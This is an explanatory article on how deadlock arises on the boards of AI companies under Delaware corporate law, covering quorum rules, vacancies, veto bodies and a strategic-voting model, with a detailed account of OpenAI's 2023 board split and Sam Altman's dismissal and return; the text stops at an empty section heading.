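# Deadlock on the boards of AI companies, and how disputes over safety decisions are settled

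## How AI companies are governed, and what a deadlock is

A company that builds advanced AI systems must decide whether to release each new model. Who decides if the head of safety wants to hold a model back, the chief executive wants to release it, and the company's six directors are split three to three?

Under company law, a board that ties has not acted, so the result is whatever would have happened without a board decision. If the company's rules require the board to approve each release, the model is not released. If the board has left releases to the chief executive, and the three worried directors were trying to stop this one, the release goes ahead. The same six people with the same opinions produce opposite results, depending on which side needed a fourth vote. The result when nobody reaches a decision is called the *default outcome*, and in a divided company it often matters more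 than anyone's arguments.

### What a board does and how it votes

The relevant law is mostly Delaware's, because most large American companies incorporate there, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noted in a 2023 explanation of its own governance. Under section 141(a) of the state's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors either manages the company's business or directs those who do. Boards of large companies do the latter by choosing and overseeing the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists the usual work of a venture-backed start-up's board as hiring and firing senior managers, approving pay, stock options and the budget, and advising on long-term questions such as a sale of the company.

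Product releases are not on that list, and section 141 does not mention them either. Management therefore decides on them unless the board, or a document that binds the company, makes them a board decision. Section 141(a) also allows the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter, to give board powers to someone else. Someone designing a company's governance who doubts that the board can settle a safety question can therefore use the charter to assign that question to others.

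Stockholders elect the directors, normally once a year. Unless the company's rules require more, a plurality is enough, so the candidates with the most votes win even if they get less than half. The holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director at any time, with or without cause. But if the directors' terms are staggered over two or three years, stockholders ordinarily need cause, and if one class of shares elected a director, only the holders of that class vote on removal without cause. A director whose term has ended stays in office until a successor takes over, so a tied election leaves the old board in place.

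Under Section 141(b), a board vote counts only if a *quorum*, or minimum number of directors, is present. The default quorum is a majority of the total number of directors. The charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) may raise it, and the bylaws may usually lower it, but never below a third. Once there is a quorum, a majority of the directors present decides for the whole board.

On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum, and three of those four can bind the company, although they are a minority of the board. If six attend, a motion needs four votes. Because the rule requires a majority of the directors present, not of the votes cast, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If three of the six vote in favour, two vote against and one abstains, the motion fails. The charter or bylaws can also require more than a majority. If a board of seven needs five votes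 to act, a motion that four directors support and three oppose fails, just as it would on a tie.

Directors can act without a meeting only if they all consent in writing. A single dissenter can therefore force the board to meet, but the other directors can still vote as they planned.

A board can delegate part of its work to a *committee* of one or more directors. The committee may use the board's powers as far as the board's resolution or the bylaws allow, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve most matters on which the law requires a stockholder vote. Like the board, it decides by a majority of those present. A committee's quorum depends on the number of members "then serving", so an empty seat makes it easier to reach. The board's quorum depends on the total number of directors, which, on the natural reading, an empty seat does not change. A committee can tie unless it has only one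 member. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee of this general kind, which can require a halt to a release.

### Who fills the seats

Shares do not all have to carry equal votes. Under section 151(a), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, a corporation may issue several *classes* of shares with full votes, limited votes or none, and section 141(d) lets the charter give one class the right to elect particular directors. Venture investors, who receive preferred shares, have long used such rights. Fan and Nguyen explain that these investors insist on board seats because owning part of a start-up is risky. Founders use share classes to keep control after they have sold most of the company. At Meta, a Class B share has ten votes and a Class A share has one, according to a shareholder resolution that the investor coalition ICCR published. At Anthropic,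 a trust holds one share that elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' company holds another that carries 50.1% of the general vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

A *split board* is one on which two parties have each chosen half, or nearly half, of the directors. The term refers only to who chose the directors and does not imply that they disagree. Directors chosen by a single party can also tie in a vote.

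Three further legal forms turn up in AI companies, each of them meant to bring in interests other than the stockholders'.

A *public benefit corporation*, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for the stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter.

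Section 365 gives the public no claim on the directors. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. An informed and disinterested decision satisfies a director's duties unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In our divided board, the three directors who would release the model and the three who would hold it back could probably all meet this test. The PBC form cannot break a tie because it widens the range of decisions a board may lawfully make.

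Courts have added little so far. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026) discusses *Drakes Landing*, the first written decision on what PBC directors owe stockholders in a change of control. *Revlon* is the rule that makes directors of an ordinary corporation pursue the highest value reasonably available when they sell control of it. The case concerned a student lender, MPower Financing, and would not easily apply to the release of an AI model.

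A *nonprofit parent* is a corporation without owners that controls a business, typically by choosing its directors. OpenAI has such a parent, the OpenAI Foundation. In Delaware, a nonprofit usually has members instead of stockholders, and section 141(j) lets its charter depart far from the ordinary rules, including by setting a quorum of less than a third of the directors or a quite different scheme of management. How a nonprofit's board can stall therefore depends first on its charter, since the statute supplies only the rules the charter leaves out.

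A *purpose trust* holds property for a purpose and is valid without beneficiaries, under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020). In an ordinary private trust, beneficiaries can complain to a court if the trustees misbehave, so a purpose trust needs someone else who can enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an example. Its trust agreement lets the company enforce it, as well as groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as outside counsel. They do not list the public, which the trust is supposed to benefit, among those who can enforce it.

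### Why founders divide control

The reason for these arrangements is that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes the board towards stockholders' financial interests. The public may bear the worst consequences of a dangerous model, but it has no contract with the company and no way to charge it for the risk. Anthropic argued in 2023 that public benefit corporation status lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it, and that some other body should therefore help choose them.

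A company can avoid deadlock by giving one shareholder a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta on a holding of roughly 13%, according to the resolution *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, posted by PRI. If Meta's directors split evenly, he could end the deadlock by electing different ones, but no one inside the company can overrule him. Meta's management disputes this. According to Boardroom Alpha's summary, it responded to a 2026 proposal for one vote per share by pointing to a lead independent director and independent committees. These provide some oversight, but directors who depend on Zuckerberg's votes for their seats are badly placed to refuse him anything he really wants.

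*Dual control* means that two people or bodies each hold power over the same decision or the same company. Each can check the other, but they may also fail to reach a decision.

### Three ways for a decision to stall

*Deadlock* is a state in which a body cannot make a decision it must make, because its votes tie or each side can block the other. Delaware's statute is narrower. Section 226(a), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, allows the Court of Chancery to appoint a *custodian*, a person who acts for the company in place of its divided board or stockholders, in two kinds of division. In the first, the stockholders cannot agree on successors to directors whose terms have ended. In the second, the directors are too divided to reach the required vote, the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury as a result, and the stockholders cannot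 end the division. Six directors who tie over one model and agree about everything else are deadlocked on that model, but their division probably falls far short of what the statute requires.

People use "deadlock" loosely for three different predicaments, and a cure for one of them can be useless for another.

**A tie within one body** occurs when its members split evenly, as in the case of the six directors. An odd number of seats prevents this as long as everyone attends and votes. But a board of seven can be left with six voting directors if one falls ill, resigns, or has a conflict of interest. When a director has a personal stake in a transaction, section 144 protects the deal from certain legal challenges if a majority of the disinterested directors approve it. On a board of seven with one interested member, that requires four of the six disinterested directors, so a three-to-three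 split is not enough.

Like a board, trustees who jointly hold shares can deadlock if they divide evenly over how to vote them. Under the Delaware Code, each faction may then vote the shares proportionally, or someone may ask a court to appoint an additional person to vote with the trustees, unless the document that set up the arrangement provides otherwise. Splitting the vote lets an election go ahead, but the trustees' votes may cancel each other out.

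**Two bodies that can block each other.** Two bodies can deadlock even when the members of each agree among themselves. Fan and Nguyen note that holders of preferred shares in start-ups often have a veto over significant corporate actions. If a board voted seven to nothing to sell the company and the preferred holders unanimously refused, the sale would not happen. Adding an eighth director or giving the chair a second vote would not change that. The statute's test for divided directors probably would not help either, since the directors all agree.

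A veto produces a deadlock in this sense only when the other side can refuse something too. If a safety committee can stop a release and nobody can overrule it, the committee's decision settles the matter, even if the chief executive dislikes it. But suppose the committee will not allow a release without six more months of tests, and the company's board will not pay for the tests. Each can prevent what the other wants, so the model remains unreleased while they argue.

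A governing body can have too few members to act. If four of seven directors leave, the remaining three fall short of the default quorum of four, so they cannot approve or forbid a release even if they all agree. This is one form of *governance vacuum*, a period in which nobody can validly or effectively exercise a power, usually because seats are empty or because people dispute who holds them. A governance vacuum is not strictly a deadlock, because it can occur without any disagreement between members.

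Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, section 223 lets a majority of the remaining directors fill empty seats, even if they are fewer than a quorum. A sole remaining director can also do so. If a particular class of shares elects certain directors, only the remaining directors elected by that class may fill vacancies among them. If no directors are left, any officer or stockholder may call a meeting to elect some or ask the court to order an election. If two people claim the same seat, section 225 lets the court decide who holds it.

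A tied vote can turn into a lack of quorum. On the board of six in our opening example, a quorum is four. If three directors expect a tie but fear that one of their side may waver, they can stay away from the meeting. The other three are then one short of a quorum, and the board can no longer decide about the model or anything else.

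## Finding where a decision can stall

The risk of deadlock should be assessed for each decision rather than for a company's structure as a whole, because a board that ties over releasing a model may still agree on the budget. For a decision such as releasing a model, pausing a training run or dismissing the chief executive, the assessment starts with a list of everyone whose agreement is needed and the document that gives each of them that power. That document may be the charter or bylaws, but investors' rights are often in a separate agreement among stockholders, and a committee's powers are often in the board resolution that created it.

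The next step is to ask how each person or body on the list could fail to give an answer. The board may tie, or an absence or recusal may leave it with an even number of votes. It may have too few directors for a quorum. A class of shares or an investor may withhold consent, or a second body may refuse to agree. The people who appoint the directors may be unable to appoint anyone. The question may also never reach the board because nobody raises it.

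### Ties and missing members

A motion fails on a tie, and ties are common on small boards whose members are undecided. If each member votes independently and is as likely to vote for a motion as against it, a board of four ties 37.5% of the time, because six of the sixteen possible vote combinations are two against two. A board of six ties 31.3% of the time and a board of eight 27.3%, so adding two members makes ties only slightly less common. Under the same assumptions, a motion passes half the time on a board of seven but only 34.4% of the time on a board of six, so a board with an even number of members gives an advantage to whoever prefers the default outcome.

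If six directors vote independently and each has an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, they will tie only about 8% of the time. But if they form two blocs of three, and each bloc always votes together, they will tie on every question that divides the blocs. On a split board, who chose the directors matters more than how many there are, because the blocs predict contested decisions better than individual odds do.

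The Delaware Code lets a charter give some directors more votes than others, so a board with an odd number of directors can still tie. For example, if one of five directors has two votes, the board has six votes and can split three to three.

An odd number of votes gives less protection than it seems to. If each of seven directors independently attends 95% of meetings, exactly six will turn up about a quarter of the time. Suppose the seven divide into a bloc of four and a bloc of three, the quorum is four, and a motion needs a majority of those present. If all of the three attend, everything depends on how many of the four do:

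| Present from the bloc of four | Present from the bloc of three | Votes needed | Who can pass a motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | The four |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Neither bloc |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | The three |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | The three |
| 0 | 3 | No quorum | Neither bloc |

If one member of the bloc of four is absent, the vote ties and the board stalls. If a second is absent, the minority can outvote the bloc and use the board's powers, which is arguably worse for the bloc than a tie. A designer who plans only for ties will miss this. Empty seats, which OpenAI's board had in 2023, affect the vote in the same way as absences but usually last longer.

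A director may recuse herself, or step aside, because of a personal interest. Under section 144, interested directors may count towards the quorum for the transaction in question, so a recusal need not stop the meeting, but the result can depend on whether the director leaves. Suppose six directors attend, one recuses herself, and the other five vote three to two in favour. If she has left the meeting, five directors are present and three votes are enough. If she stays but doesn't vote, six are present, and on a literal reading of section 141(b) the motion needs four votes and fails.

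*Counting votes at a shareholders meeting* (2005) describes a dispute over a stockholder vote in which a Delaware court distinguished between abstaining and having no authority to vote. But the bylaws in that case counted only shares "entitled to vote", and the statutory rule for directors has no such phrase. It is safer for the bylaws to say how to count a recused director.

### Empty seats

In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020), the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed that a board's quorum is based on its total number of seats, including vacant ones.

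Vacant seats can leave a board without a quorum even when most of its sitting directors attend. In *Belle Isle v. MacBean*, an older case that Laster discusses, the stockholders had increased the number of seats from seven to ten, but the new ones were never filled. Five years later, four of the seven directors met and issued 75,000 shares. The court held the issue invalid because four directors, though enough for a quorum on a board of seven seats, were too few for a board of ten. A company that creates seats for independent directors before it has found any makes a quorum harder to reach.

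Applied Energetics, a small defence technology company, had a three-seat board and lost its directors one by one. In February 2016 one of the two remaining directors resigned after disagreeing with the other, George Farley, about whether to revive the business. Farley asked at least seven people to join the board, and all of them declined. Five days after the resignation, he signed a "Written Consent of Board of Directors" giving himself twenty million shares. He also awarded himself another five million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year.

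The court held that Farley had no power to do any of this. The three-seat board needed two directors for a quorum, so he could not hold a valid meeting alone. The defence argued that he could act without a meeting, because the law allows written decisions if all the directors consent, and he was the only director left. Laster rejected this because written consent replaces the meeting but doesn't remove the need for a quorum. If it did, a sole remaining director would not need the special power to fill vacancies that the statute provides. Farley had that power, but he could not find anyone to appoint.

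Almost three years passed before a court found that Farley had probably lacked authority to act alone. One law firm had helped him prepare the documents, and another had written that the shares would be valid. Stockholders who sued him in 2017 challenged the share issues but not his authority, and the company did not question it either in its first complaint in 2018. Laster's decision did not settle the matter, because section 205 of the statute allows the court to validate corporate acts that lacked proper authorisation, and he declined to rule this out.

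The case concerned shares and pay at a nearly dormant company, but the quorum rule applies whatever the board is deciding. If an AI company's rules required its board to approve each release, the signature of one director on a three-seat board would not count as approval. The company might well release the product anyway, and if nobody objected for a while, the lack of a working board could go unnoticed.

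### Consents, second bodies and appointments

When a class of shares has to consent to a decision, the outcome can depend on how the company counts the class's vote. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 216* says that a class voting separately needs a quorum of a majority of its shares, and that a majority of the shares present then decides most questions. Some decisions instead need a majority of all the shares in the class. If a class has 100 shares, and the 60 at the meeting vote 40 to 20 in favour, the motion passes under the first rule, which requires 31 votes, but fails under the second, which requires 51.

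Under the second rule, opponents can block a proposal by doing nothing, as the Delaware Court of Chancery noted in *Salama v. Simon*. An investor can do the same if a contract requires its consent but sets no deadline for an answer. The investor may have no objection to the model but find it useful to keep the company waiting.

Some decisions need two approvals. Before 2023, for example, a charter amendment that increased the number of shares a company could issue needed a majority of all its shares and a majority of the class that was to grow, according to the copy of *Salama* on the Delaware Courts website. If two bodies would each approve 70% of proposals, and they judge independently, both will approve only 49%. With three such bodies, the figure is 34%. This lower rate is not necessarily a fault, since a second approval is meant to stop proposals that the first body should have refused.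 Listing the versions of a decision that each body would accept shows whether there is a risk of deadlock. If some version appears on both lists, the likely problem is delay. If none does, the default outcome will probably prevail.

The next step is to find out who appoints the directors. At QLess, which makes software for managing queues, the founder chose two directors, two investors chose one each, and the founder and investors had to agree on a fifth, independent director. The board dismissed the founder as chief executive in 2019, which, under an agreement among the parties, created a sixth seat for his successor (Slights, 2020, *Palisades Growth Capital II, L.P. v. Bäcker*).

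One investor's director resigned that September. The investor had the exclusive right to replace him, and could have done so by written consent. But the company's lawyer wrongly advised that the board had to vote on the replacement, so the investor waited for a board meeting. The day before the meeting, the independent director resigned too. That left the founder, his father and the other investor's director, since the new chief executive had not yet formally joined the board. At the meeting the founder claimed a majority of two to one, dismissed the new chief executive and took back the job.

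Slights held that the investor's candidate had never validly joined the board. He still voided what the founder and his father had done, because they had deceived the other directors into attending by letting them believe that the successor would get his seat. If the founder and his father had been more candid, the result might have been different. The investor still had the right to appoint a director, but the right failed because the people who held it did not know how to use it.

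The founder and the investors had to agree on who would fill the independent seat, but they were also the people most likely to need an independent director to settle their disputes. Legal advice could not have fixed this weakness. The seat was still empty when the case came to trial.

Stockholders can also fail to elect anyone. The court can then order a meeting, and under section 211 of the Delaware Code the shares represented there form a quorum, whatever the charter says, so a faction cannot prevent the election by staying away. But if the shares belong to a trust with too few trustees to act, a stockholder meeting does not fill the vacancies among the trustees. It helps to trace the chain of appointments back to see who chooses the people who appoint directors, and whether they can tie too.

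### Questions that never reach the board

If no rule requires the board to approve releases, the chief executive can release a model without the board hearing about it, even if five of the seven directors would have refused. The minutes will show no tie or veto, because the board never voted.

A rule that sends "major" releases to the board is only a partial answer, because somebody has to decide which releases are major. If the chief executive does, he also decides whether the board has a say. Directors also have limited legal reasons to investigate for themselves. The Delaware Code protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, on matters she reasonably believes to be within their competence. A good test is to take a past release and find out who approved it and what the directors knew by then.

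### Blocking a change that everyone prefers

*Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) describes how a board can stall even when every seat is full and the number of directors is odd. The directors all agree that a proposal is an improvement, but vote it down because they are thinking about the next vote.

In the model, a board of at least three directors votes once in each of two periods. Each time, a single alternative needs more than half of the votes to replace the policy in place, which might be a chief executive. Every policy has a type and a value between 0 and 1. All directors care about the value, and each gets an extra benefit *b* when the policy in place is of her favourite type. The next alternative is of that type with probability *p*, and she gives the second period a weight of δ relative to the first. No majority of directors shares a favourite type,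 which makes the board "diverse" in the paper's terms.

In the second vote, only a minority of directors can have a favourite at stake, so the others decide, and they choose the policy with the higher value. If the board voted only once, there would be no deadlock.

At the first vote, however, each director knows what will happen at the second. If the board leaves a policy of value *x* in place, the next alternative will replace it only if it is worth more than *x*, which has a probability of 1 − *x*. The better today's policy is, the smaller her chance of getting her favourite later. If neither of today's options is her favourite, her expected payoff is

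*x* + δ[(1 + *x*²)/2 + (1 − *x*)*pb*].

The first term is today's value. Inside the brackets, the first part is the expected value of whatever is in place after the second vote, and the second part is the private benefit she can hope for. Comparing an existing policy of value *v*₀ with a better one of value *v*₁, she votes to keep the worse policy if

*pb* ≥ 1/δ + (*v*₀ + *v*₁)/2.

Suppose the chief executive is worth 0.2 and a candidate is worth 0.6, with *p* = 0.3, *b* = 4 and δ = 2. A director's expected payoff is 3.16 from keeping the chief executive and 2.92 from hiring the candidate. If neither person is anyone's favourite, all the directors face the same payoffs, so they keep the bad chief executive. They do so because a good successor would be hard to replace later, while he would be easy to replace. If the directors cared less about the future, with δ = 1, the payoff would be 1.68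 from keeping him and 1.76 from hiring the candidate, so they would hire the candidate.

The same incentive can make a board replace a good chief executive with a worse one, which Donaldson and colleagues call "anti-deadlock". Their main example is Uber, which spent months without a chief executive in 2017 while its eight directors argued. According to press reports, some people thought that Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive and still a director, wanted a weak successor so that he could come back. Piacentino adds, in Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards*, that everyone seemed to agree that any candidate would be better than none. The case fits the model, but ordinary disagreement about the candidates could also explain the vacancy.

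The paper cites a 2014 survey in which 67% of directors reported being unable to decide some issues, and 30% had encountered a dispute that threatened the company's survival. Neither figure measures how often directors blocked something they actually preferred.

In the model, a board on which a majority shares a favourite does not deadlock in this way, because the majority expects to win later votes. But it will also impose its preferences at the shareholders' expense. Donaldson and colleagues find that shareholders do better with a diverse board if directors' private preferences are weak, and usually with an aligned one if they are strong. Giving existing directors some influence over new appointments can also help, since a director who expects allies to join her has less reason to keep a weak chief executive. ECGI's *Deadlock on the Board*, a shorter account of the work, warns against too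 much diversity and recommends encouraging shorter tenures and not giving shareholders full control over elections.

In the model, *p* cannot exceed one in seven on a board of seven, so if both periods count equally, a director's private preference for their favourite must be worth more than seven times the difference between the worst possible policy and the best. That seems a demanding condition, although a longer second period relaxes it. In a version of the model with no final vote, the directors eventually replace a very bad policy, once a good enough alternative comes along.

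Several other assumptions look doubtful at an AI company. In the paper's model, directors agree about a policy's value and differ only in what else they want, whereas directors who disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous disagree about the value itself. The model can partly represent this, since a director's private preference can stand for a different belief about whether a policy will succeed. But a board can block a change that everyone prefers only if such a change exists, and it may not when directors disagree about the danger.

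The model also gives nobody a veto. The work of Dziuda and Loeper, which the paper contrasts with its own, may be a better guide where two bodies must both agree. In their work, people with vetoes try to lock in the default outcome they like, which sounds closer to a safety committee and a company board arguing over a release.

Most importantly, the board in Donaldson and colleagues' model can replace any policy later. That is realistic for a decision like hiring a chief executive, who can be dismissed, but not for publishing an AI model's weights, which cannot be taken back. Donaldson and colleagues also ask what is best for shareholders, while an AI company may have divided control so that shareholders' interests would not settle everything. In that case, their advice to let existing directors influence appointments could weaken the independent check that the structure was meant to provide.

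### Six questions to ask

The following questions apply to any structure, but the answers may differ between decisions, so it is best to write down separate answers for releasing a model, withdrawing one and dismissing the chief executive.

1. **Who may approve?** Give the body, the quorum and the number of votes, and say whether the majority is of the seats, of those present or of the votes cast. Then repeat the count with one member missing, and with two.
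2. **Who may stop it?** Include anyone who can do so by staying silent or staying away, and anyone who controls something the decision needs, such as money for tests.
3. **What happens without a decision?** An unreleased model may stay unreleased, but a model already in use will normally stay in use. The same tied board can therefore be cautious about the first and permissive about the second.
4. **Who breaks a tie?** Check whether that person belongs to one of the blocs, or owes the job to one. If a tie-breaker needs the consent of both sides to take office, assume that the post will be empty when a dispute begins.
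5. **How fast?** Add up the time needed to call a meeting, reach a quorum and obtain every consent, and compare it with the time the danger allows. A procedure that takes three weeks cannot stop a release planned for Friday.
6. **Who is told?** Someone outside the disagreement should learn that a vote tied, that a seat is empty or that a consent is overdue. At Applied Energetics the resignation that left Farley alone was public, and he went on acting as the board for two years.

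## The OpenAI board of 2023: empty seats, a split and a dismissal

OpenAI had nine directors at the start of 2023 and six by the autumn. On 16 November four of the six decided to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within a week he had his job back and three of the four had given up their seats. A majority supported dismissing Altman, so the board was not deadlocked over that decision. It got stuck before the vote, when it could not fill its empty seats, and afterwards, when almost nobody at the company would carry out the decision.

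Much of the evidence is sworn testimony from a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor. He accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict does not settle whose account of 2023 is right. The witnesses were also describing events more than two years old, and most of them had a reputation to defend.

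### How nine directors became six

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reproduces the list of directors in OpenAI's tax filing for 2021. It has ten names, but Helen Toner seems to have taken over another director's seat during the year, which leaves nine. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman.

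Hoffman announced in March 2023 that he was leaving to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, because he had also co-founded Inflection AI, which makes a chatbot. According to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), he had not wanted to go, but Altman had insisted. Zilis left the same month. She had children with Musk, who was starting his own AI company, and in a text message shown at the trial, she told a friend on 25 February that she would have to resign. Some directors had wanted her out earlier. According to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, Brockman testified that the board had held a vote, and that he and Sutskever had persuaded those directors to keep her because she helped to manage Musk's frustrations with OpenAI. Hurd left in the summer to run for president.

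Each of these resignations had its own reason, and none was part of a plan to dismiss Altman. But together they reduced the votes needed to pass a motion, with everyone attending, from five on a board of nine or eight to four on a board of seven or six. The four directors who dismissed Altman would have been one vote short in February but had enough by April. If Hoffman and Zilis had both stayed, the four would have needed a fifth vote even after Hurd left.

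In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible. He agreed that he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to change, by which he meant "that the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." The "rapid departures" of other directors brought about that change. Altman, who had pressed Hoffman to leave, apparently either had not considered how departures would affect the majority or had expected to fill the seats with people he liked.

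### Vacancies that neither side could fill

OpenAI's nonprofit had no stockholders, and its directors chose new directors. After Hurd left, three of the six remaining directors were insiders and three were independent. The board had a weakness similar to that of the split boards described earlier, although no two parties had each chosen half of it. If a new director needed four votes, neither group could appoint one without a vote from the other.

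The directors had been quarrelling for more than a year, partly over who should replace members who had left, according to *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison's summary of reporting by The New York Times. Semafor reported that Altman had been trying to add directors in the months before his dismissal.

Each side's aims are less certain. TBPN Digest (2025), an automated summary of technology news, reports that the board was deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to add, and that Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates the others wanted. Because the summary is automated, its claims need confirmation before they can count as evidence, though they are consistent with the other reports. A candidate's qualifications may also have mattered less than usual. A new member would vote on every later dispute, including any about Altman's job,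 so both sides had reason to consider whose ally that person would be.

Reporters and commentators, rather than the directors, seem to have chosen the word "deadlock". In their testimony the directors talked mostly about trust. Toner said that "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight led to the dismissal (Fortune, 2026). McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and said that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could believe its chief executive (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The accounts of the vacancies support calling them a deadlock in the sense used here, since each side could block the other's candidates, but they do not establish that the board ever voted on a candidate and tied. Directors who expected a three-three tie may not have held a vote.

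With appointments blocked, removing a director became the quicker way to change the majority. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that, as Sutskever recalled, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman complained that criticism from a director would look bad while regulators were investigating the company, and he raised the matter with other directors one by one. According to people who spoke to BNN Bloomberg (2023), he misrepresented some directors' views to others and suggested they agreed that Toner should resign.

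Without Toner there would have been five directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had a majority. They could then have filled the other seats as they liked, provided they agreed. Sutskever testified that he had supported Toner's removal "at least at one point", and Brockman supported it too. Brockman had also wanted D'Angelo to leave, or at least to stay out of some decisions, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. Hoffman had faced much the same objection, but D'Angelo kept his seat and became one of the four who voted Altman out.

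### Four votes out of six

The stalemate ended when Sutskever changed sides. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He did not send it to the whole board, and he used a format that would disappear after it was read. Sutskever said that if Altman had known about the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear".

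Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever believed what she told him and did not check it with the others involved. Murati later testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). One passage of the memo dealt with whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed review by the safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. Asked in 2025 whether the model had gone through that review, Sutskever said he didn't know.

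On 16 November Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They had held a secret video call of about 15 minutes that afternoon, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Altman got no notice. He was in Las Vegas for a motor race the next day when he joined what he thought was a call with Sutskever and found the three independent directors on the line too.

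Four out of six directors is a majority, but it may not have been enough under Delaware's default rules. Directors who act without a meeting must all consent in writing, and Altman and Brockman had not. If the video call was the meeting, two directors had no chance to attend it. And if OpenAI's rules had still provided for nine seats and the usual quorum, the four would have been one short, like the directors in *Belle Isle*. None of this shows that the dismissal was invalid, because a nonprofit's charter can change these rules. The law firm that later reviewed the dismissal accepted that the board had the power to dismiss Altman. His supporters fought the decision by threatening to leave rather than by disputing the quorum. A board planning a similar dismissal should still check these rules first, because its opponents may go to court instead.

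### From Friday to Wednesday

OpenAI announced the dismissal on Friday 17 November. The only reason it gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it offered no examples. The four directors had removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned. McCauley testified that the directors soon heard that Brockman and Altman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

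Fortune (2023) reported that by Saturday angry investors were pressing for Altman's return. OpenAI's executives spent that evening negotiating his return and the board's resignation. According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a proposal that weekend to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He did not know which side had suggested it. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The proposal failed after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

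By Sunday the talks had reached "an impasse over the makeup and role of the board", according to Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023). The directors had been divided over the same subject all year, but now investors, executives and Microsoft had joined the dispute. D'Angelo was looking for a set of directors everyone would accept. Altman texted Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo that the proposed board would not work.

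Text messages that Field describes suggest that Murati had used her powers as interim chief executive to try to rehire Altman, and that D'Angelo knew. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. The board also declared that it "firmly stands by its decision" to dismiss Altman.

By then Nadella had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. On Monday employees sent the board a letter threatening to accept unless it reinstated Altman and Brockman, appointed two new lead independent directors and resigned in full. By Field's count, more than 750 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

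Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had a majority after Sutskever changed his mind, because only four directors remained once Altman and Brockman were off the board. As long as they had a quorum, the three could have confirmed Shear as chief executive, appointed new directors and waited to see which employees actually left.

The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, when OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) lists its three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, the economist; and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, and Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain theirs. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old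 ones. The earlier dispute may have been about adding a safety expert, but the board ended it with fewer safety specialists than before.

### What the WilmerHale review found

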